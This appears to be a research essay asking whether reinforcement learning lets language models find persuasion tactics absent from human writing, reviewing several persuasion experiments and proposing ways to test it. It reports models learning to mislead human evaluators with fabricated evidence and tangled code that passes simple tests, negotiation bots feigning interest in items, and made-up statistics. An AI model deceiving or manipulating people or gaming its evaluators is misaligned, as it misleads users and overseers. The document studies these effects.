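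Cunningham calls the ability behind such judgments tacit knowledge, and models it by treating a text's persuasiveness as the sum of the separate effects of the features it contains. Suppose a fundraising letter can name a child, state a price and give a deadline. These change the average gift by +6, +4 and −3 pence, but a fundraiser believes the effects are +6, −2 and +3. She therefore names a child and gives a deadline, which adds 3 pence, when naming a child and stating a price would have added 10.

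Donors may be unable to explain this either, but it shows in their gifts. A reward model trained on enough gifts would estimate the true effects, and the charity could then compare all eight possible letters. With 20 features there would be about a million possible letters, too many for a person to compare but not for a computer. The calculation assumes that the effects add together, which often won't be true of real appeals.

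The best letter may combine familiar features in a way that no fundraiser ever has. If so, feedback has led to a recombined tactic, and step 3 fails for combinations even if it holds for single moves. Cunningham cites work in which people preferred summaries from a model trained on human ratings to human-written summaries 70% of the time. He warns that the human writers may not have been aiming for the qualities that the raters judged.

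Jones and Bergen go further and suggest that RL might produce arguments that persuade in ways "unfathomable to human operators", much as it has trained programs to play Go better than their developers. Tacit knowledge alone does not support this suggestion, because in Cunningham's example an analyst could identify the winning features. It would need evidence that RL can find answers that the starting model would produce extremely rarely, and researchers still disagree about how often RL does this.

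### A practical bound

A defender of the argument can drop the claim that new tactics are impossible and argue instead that finding them would take too much searching. Many useful protections work this way. A six-digit lock has a million combinations, so a thief who gets three tries almost certainly won't open it, even though one with unlimited time would.

Feedback from real people is slow and noisy. By the earlier estimate, a tactic must appear about 30 times before it can be judged. If each conversation with a paid participant costs £1, testing a tactic that appears once in a million conversations would take 30 million conversations and cost the charity £30 million. Testing one that appears once in a thousand would cost £30,000. The charity could afford to test only the more common tactic, even though both have nonzero probability.

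The chatbot also learns very little from each conversation. A gift of between 0 and 100 whole pence has 101 possible values, so it carries at most log₂(101), or about 6.7 bits, of information, and most gifts carry much less because they depend on so many other things. A written demonstration, by contrast, provides a correction at every token. Identifying a ten-step plan with 100 options at each step takes about 66 bits, so RL seems poorly suited to inventing long, unfamiliar routines from donations alone.

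This is a serious argument against expecting elaborate new tactics from a small training run, but it gives much less support to the other two conclusions. Picking the best of 100 familiar tactics takes only about 6.6 bits of information, and learning whether to use one of them on parents takes a single bit. The charity could collect that much evidence fairly easily, even if gifts are a noisy signal. The difficulty of discovering tactics therefore protects people mainly from those a model rarely produces, and hardly at all from better choices among common ones.

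The lock also becomes much weaker if it clicks at each correct digit, because a thief then needs at most ten tries per digit, or 60 in total. RL gets similar feedback only with tactics whose early steps already improve the donor's replies.

Some developers can also get feedback without paying for it. Jones and Bergen mention clicks, users' sentiment and agreement in conversation as cheap signals that a company could train on. They also cite evidence that language models' judgments of persuasiveness correlate fairly well with people's, so feedback could be even cheaper. Using models as judges would let developers test far more replies during RL, though the trained model might then learn to persuade the judges instead of people.

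A practical bound is therefore specific to a developer, a source of feedback and a period of time. If the number of conversations available for training doubled every year, a developer who could train on a million now could train on a billion in ten years. A company whose chatbot held 30 million conversations a day could collect in one day the evidence that would cost the charity £30 million.

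## Which kinds of absence the persuasion experiments test

Researchers can show that training gave a chatbot a new tactic only if they know how often it used the tactic before and after training. Most experiments on persuasive language models measure only the effect on the listener. A larger effect could come from a new tactic or from using an old one more often, more skilfully or on different people. Knowing how many replies the software sampled and how it chose among them helps narrow down these explanations.

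### Choosing the best of twelve replies

The political study by Hackenburg and colleagues is the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 participants in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for it, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers tried two ways of making open models more persuasive. One was to fine-tune a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The other was best-of-n, in which their reward model picked one of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. Best-of-n added 2.32 percentage points to the average change of opinion, while imitation added 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance. Best-of-n raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points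 to about 9, similar to the effect of a 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

Best-of-n can make a reply at most n times as likely as before. If each of 12 candidates has a probability p of using a certain tactic, the reward model can select the tactic only when at least one candidate uses it. Even if the reward model always scores the tactic highest, the tactic appears in 1 − (1 − p)^12 of the replies, which is less than 12 × p. One of the three studies used 20 candidates, which raises the limit a little.

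| Tactic's share of ordinary replies | Highest share with 12 candidates | Highest share with 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 72% | 88% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0012% | 0.0020% |

The KL divergence has a limit too. Let u be the share of the model's possible replies that score lower than a given reply, and assume no ties. The best of 12 replies falls below a given u only if all 12 do, which has probability u^12. Selection therefore multiplies a reply's probability by the slope of that curve, 12 × u^11. The factor is 12 for the very best reply and about 1/170 for one in the middle. The divergence is the average of ln(12 × u^11) over the winning replies. Since ln u averages −1/12 for those replies, this comes to

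ln 12 − 11/12 ≈ 1.57 nats.

With 20 candidates, it is about 2.05 nats.

A tactic spread over several turns can gain more probability, because selection repeats at each turn. Without selection, three replies that each have a 1% chance would occur together in one conversation in a million. If the reward model scored each of them above the alternatives, they would occur together in about one in 680. The persuasive conversations lasted seven turns on average, so the divergence over a whole conversation could reach 11 nats, slightly more than the smaller budget in Cohen and colleagues' experiment with the silent teacher. A tactic would gain this much only if the reward model already scored its early steps above the alternatives.

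The size of the average gain also suggests that most of it came from fairly common replies. A tactic with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would appear among the candidates in about 8% of seven-turn conversations. To account for all 2.32 points, it would have to add about 29 points in each of those conversations, more than three times the effect of a typical conversation. Many rare tactics could together produce the same gain, but each would need a large effect.

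The reward model helped commercial models much less, adding 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies may be more alike, giving the reward model less variety to choose from. They also note that all the candidate replies in a conversation followed the same prompt. With a storytelling prompt, the reward model could pick the best story but could not switch to statistics. They expect choosing among replies written under different prompts to work better.

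### What the reward model chose

The replies that the reward model chose for the open models contained slightly more information, with 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation, but the share of claims that were accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the amount of information is central to how these models persuade. Of their eight prompts, the one asking for facts and evidence worked best. Its effect was 27% larger than that of a basic prompt that only asked the model to be persuasive. Prompts for deep canvassing and for appeals to the user's moral values did worse than the basic prompt. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

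At that rate, 1.15 extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rest might come from better-chosen facts, clearer wording or a tactic nobody counted. The main results cover opinions, claims and accuracy, but not how often the models used each tactic with and without the reward model.

Many of the claims were false. When asked for information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. A particular false statistic may never have appeared in human text, but making up statistics is an old tactic. Fabrication also wasn't clearly what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

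The study also tested retargeting on real people. Some models received information about the participant, such as their initial opinion, their reasons for it, their age and their political views. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. A large effect on a few people could produce a similar average. If tailored appeals moved 2% of participants by 21 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would be about 0.42 points. Models without the personal information could still adapt to what participants wrote during the conversation, so the comparison measures only the effect of the extra information.

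### More facts, delivered faster

In their later study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues used commercial models without training them to persuade. They told the models to provide information, as the most successful prompt in the political study had done, and compared them with several groups of people in four experiments totaling 18,978 conversations.

The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still changed people's opinions by 4.6 points more on average than the debaters did.

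The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour coaching sessions. A tool let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, the debaters made 54% more factual claims, but their average effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead disappeared when it had to match the debaters' message length and reply time. In the earlier conversations, the debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI had averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. With the AI limited to about 55 words per message and its replies delayed by about 92 seconds, the difference between it and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

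The unrestricted AI had a greater effect than expert humans, but there is no evidence that it used a tactic unknown to them. Giving a listener many facts is an old approach, the debaters also used it, and the researchers had asked the AI to use it. They found that the average number of claims predicted the effects of the human and AI groups very well. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, so false claims seem to have helped as well.

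But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The restricted AI made about 12 claims per conversation. The 54% increase amounted to about 1.6 claims, so the coached debaters must have made only four or five. If the number were all that mattered, the restricted AI should have beaten them. The debaters may have chosen better claims or compensated in some other way.

The tie doesn't rule out a new tactic either. A tactic that needs 300 words to set up would disappear along with the long messages. The coaching results are some evidence against a simple trick, because the debaters could have copied one from the AI's replies. But eight hours may be too little time to learn a complicated routine from examples.

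It is also unclear whether the AI's conversations were unusual as text. A live chat in which one person makes 37 factual claims may be rare among human chats, but a policy report can easily contain more. The researchers changed length and delay together, so the result doesn't show how much of the AI's advantage came from either one.

In the fundraising experiment described at the start, people rated the AI higher than the professional canvassers on all seven persuasive mechanisms in the questionnaire, including escalating commitment. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. Because the ratings record what the donors noticed, they do not identify what the AI did.

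Much of the advantage was temporary. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

### Reinforcement learning with a simulated listener

Unlike best-of-n, RL can build on a rare success from one conversation to the next. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used RL to train a small model to persuade another model.

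Their approach comes from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory about a sender who decides what to reveal to a rational receiver. Suppose that a donor gives only if she thinks a charity is at least 50% likely to be effective, and she starts at 30%. If the charity always reveals the truth, she gives 30% of the time. But the charity could commit to a report that is always favourable if it is effective and favourable in three out of seven cases if it isn't. A favourable report then leaves her exactly 50% sure, because

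0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5,

and she gives 60% of the time. The charity has doubled its donations through its choice of what to reveal, even though the donor understands exactly how it writes its reports.

Cheng and You rewarded Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, for moving a simulated listener, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, towards a claim. They trained it on about 2,700 examples based on online debates and other collections of arguments. Training raised the average gain over three rounds of conversation from 0.21 to 0.38 points on a seven-point scale. The trained model also did better against two listeners it hadn't trained with. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model without this training, gained far more (1.27 points).

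The KL penalty put almost no limit on what the model could learn. The penalty rate was only 0.001, so an advantage of 0.1 in reward would multiply a tactic's odds by e^100 under the reweighting formula. The number of samples was a much tighter limit. If the software drew ten replies for each example in a single pass through the data, it would sample 27,000 replies, and a tactic with a probability of one in a million would have less than a 3% chance of appearing.

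In the published transcripts, RL changed the model's style in ways familiar from human debate. In an argument about banning smartphones for children, the untrained model kept repeating that children should learn "digital citizenship". After RL, one version admitted that too much screen time can be harmful before arguing against a ban, and another cited studies by author and year. The reward depended only on the listener's opinion, so it did not require the studies to be real.

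Cheng and You also used language models to label the strategies of smaller and larger models from an existing list. The most common strategies were evidence, credibility and impact, but this method could not detect a strategy outside the list.

The simulated listener could be very unlike a person. In one transcript, it began with no opinion on whether ice melts into water when heated. The trained model responded with the temperature and pressure at which ice, water and vapour can coexist. Cheng and You asked 45 people to judge 149 transcripts, and they found the listener's changes of opinion broadly reasonable. But the persuader in those transcripts was DeepSeek-R1, so the check did not cover the tactics the small model learned through RL.

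### Learning from finished arguments

Dalmiere and colleagues tested models from several stages of training on real readers. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that refused fewer requests than the original. It still refused to write persuasively, so they first trained it to imitate conspiracy websites. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had changed people's opinions more than the other. The 835 participants, all in the United States, each read texts on ten political issues from one of these models, GPT-4 or a neutral source.

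Training on persuasive arguments increased the average opinion change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained model. The last stage added only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This last result provides little evidence about whether RL can find new tactics. The final stage used Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which makes the better argument in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. IPO does not sample new arguments from the model, and both arguments in each pair came from the collection the model had already learned to imitate.

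Dalmiere and colleagues found a gain from imitation, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' political study, imitating successful conversations added almost nothing. The two studies had very different starting points. Hackenburg and colleagues began with models they had tuned for ordinary conversation, whereas Dalmiere and colleagues compared persuasive training with training on conspiracy websites alone. The gain that Dalmiere and colleagues found may partly reflect how weak their starting point was.

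There are also reasons to be cautious about the study as a whole. GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text, even with a persuasive prompt and information about each reader, whereas most recent experiments find that such models do persuade. Dalmiere and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, and each model's effect varied with the readers' initial opinions.

### Misleading evaluators and false interest

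Two older experiments come closer to comparing tactics before and after RL. *Deal or No Deal?*, from 2017, predates modern chatbots, and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* used models from 2023.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, people had a few minutes to judge whether a model's answer was right. On questions about a long text, they approved 41% of wrong answers before RL and 65% after RL with a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. On programming problems, the share of wrong answers they approved rose from 30% to 48%.

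The researchers read the answers to find out why. Both the starting model and the trained model made up evidence, but the starting model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained model's was more convincing and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Fabricating evidence was neither impossible nor rare for the starting model, and RL mainly made it better at doing so. This comparison describes a tendency without counts, but it is more direct than measuring how many people were fooled.

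The programming results are harder to classify. After RL, the wrong programs tended to be more tangled, with fewer separate functions. They often passed all the evaluators' simple tests, which made their mistakes harder to spot. Plenty of human code is tangled, though presumably few programmers write it that way to win approval. The tactic was therefore already present in human writing if a tactic is just a set of texts, but it could reasonably count as new if a tactic must also have a persuasive purpose.

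In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained a model to negotiate over books, hats and balls. Each player knew what the items were worth to them but not to the other player. The model first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It was then trained with RL in 4,086 simulated conversations against a fixed copy of its imitation-trained version. In the strongest version, the software also generated ten possible messages at each turn, simulated five endings for each and chose the message with the highest expected score.

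The goal-driven versions sometimes asked for an item worth no points to them so that they could give it up later. In one example, only the two hats were worth points to the model. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the human refused, it offered to take just the hats, and the human agreed. The model scored all 10 of its possible points, and the human scored 6.

Lewis and colleagues expected deceptive messages to have a low probability under the imitation model, because the human players had generally been honest. They reported no figure for this tactic. They measured how well each version predicted human messages, which shows how far its language had moved from human language but not how often the imitation model already asked for worthless items. If the imitation model made little use of the item values, it might have asked for worthless items by mistake, and RL could have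 strengthened this behavior because it increased the reward.

An extremely rare tactic was unlikely to appear in the sampled conversations. A tactic that occurred in one conversation in 1,000 would have had a 98% chance of appearing in 4,086 conversations, but one that occurred in one in a million would have had only a 0.4% chance. Choosing among ten messages raises a tactic's probability at most tenfold per turn. So if RL found false interest by trial, the imitator was probably already producing something like it fairly often.

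Lewis and colleagues trained the model from scratch, so the 5,808 negotiations are the only human conversations it learned from. Each record includes the value of every item to both players, so anyone with the dataset could count how often a person asked for an item that was worthless to them and later gave it up. Searching for the words alone would not work, because "I need the hats and the books" is an honest request when both are valuable to the speaker. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses the same game to study how language models mislead each other about the value of items, though modern models have much larger training sets.

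### The studies against the four senses

The table compares these experiments with Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbots, which learned to exploit a small group of simulated users. "Possible" means the experiment could have produced a tactic of that kind but did not test whether it had.

| Study | How the outputs changed | Zero probability | Rare | Recombined | Retargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
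| Hackenburg and colleagues, political study | Best of 12 or 20 replies | No | Limited to a 12- or 20-fold increase per reply | Possible across turns | Tested on real people; small average effect |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert study | Prompting only | No | Possible, for very dense chats | Possible | No comparison |
| Cheng and You | RL with a simulated listener | No | Possible | Possible | No comparison |
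| Dalmiere and colleagues | Imitation, then fixed pairs | No | Only if present in the examples | Possible | No comparison; every model received personal information |
| *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* | RL with a substitute for human judgments | No | Fabricated evidence was already common | Possible | No comparison |
| Lewis and colleagues | RL and best of 10 messages | No | Possible, but probably not very rare | Possible | No comparison |
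| Williams and colleagues | Repeated training on simulated ratings | No | Harmful replies were uncommon at first | Possible | Tested on simulated users; large effect |

None of the persuasion experiments could show that a tactic had zero probability in human writing, because none compared the outputs with a full pretraining corpus. Unlike the studies of puzzles and invented functions, they also did not control which combinations a model had practised.

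Only the political study and the work on misleading evaluators built rewards from real people's reactions or judgments, and of these, only the work on misleading evaluators used RL. An experiment that used RL to change real people's opinions would be closer to the situation in the imitation-bounds argument.

### A direct test

The political study may already have enough data for a partial test. The 12 candidate replies at each turn are sampled from the model before the reward model picks one. If the researchers kept the 11 rejected replies, they could count how often each tactic appeared among all the candidates and how often it appeared in the chosen replies. The first count would estimate the tactic's probability before selection, and comparing the two would show which tactics the reward model favoured.

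A full test would need an open model with a public base version and a public pretraining corpus. The fundraising charity could train such a model with RL on real donations and save copies from before and after training. It could then use four methods to investigate any unusual tactic in the trained chatbot's conversations.

First, it could score the conversations under the base model. A low score for an exact message means little by itself, but the trained chatbot can help to estimate the probability of the whole tactic. If old(y) and new(y) are the two models' probabilities for a reply y in the same conversation, then

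P_old(T) = average of [ old(y) / new(y) if y uses tactic T, and 0 otherwise ]

where the average runs over replies drawn from the trained chatbot. Suppose that half of these replies use the tactic, and that the ratio averages 1 in 50,000 among them. The estimated probability under the base model is then 1 in 100,000, without anyone having to draw 100,000 replies from it. The formula is exact if the trained chatbot can produce every wording that the base model can. In a limited sample, however, a few replies with very high ratios may dominate the average, or the sample may miss them and make the estimate too low.

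The second check is to sample the base model directly. The charity could give it the opening of a real fundraising conversation and draw a million continuations. If none used the tactic, its probability would be below about 3 in a million, by the rule for zero sightings. Software would have to do most of the reading, and even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would leave about 1,000 continuations for people to check. The charity should also sample the starting model. If a tactic is common in the base model but almost absent from the starting model, RL has probably brought back something that safety training suppressed.

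Third, the charity could search the pretraining corpus for the tactic by meaning as well as by wording. A single real example would prove that the tactic's probability in human writing isn't zero. If the search found the individual moves but not the whole sequence, the charity could compare the moves' frequencies with the thresholds for a recombined tactic. It should count descriptions of the tactic separately from texts that carry it out. For a retargeted tactic, it would also need to count how often people used the tactic with and without the relevant cue.

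Finally, experts could read a mixture of conversations from human fundraisers, the starting model and the trained chatbot, without knowing who wrote each one. The charity would have to match the lengths of the messages, since a 294-word message would reveal the AI. The experts should describe each tactic in their own words before seeing any list, and then say whether they had seen it before. The canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' attitude experiment had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. If a canvasser with that much experience had never seen a tactic, and would have remembered it, the tactic probably occurs in fewer than 3 in 10,000 conversations like theirs.

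The charity would also have to check that the tactic raises money. It could tell the starting model to use the tactic in a random half of new conversations, then compare donations between the two halves. If there were no difference, the trained chatbot might have picked up a harmless habit while learning something else. The tactic could also work only on donors who show a particular cue, so the charity would need enough conversations to compare those donors with everyone else.

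Outside researchers may have trouble getting the data. For the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations but withheld the rest under a UK AI Security Institute policy. They explain that the conversations often contain personal information, and that transcripts with measured effects could help someone train a more persuasive model. The charity would face the same difficulty, because anyone given its records to check for a new tactic could also learn from them how to use it.
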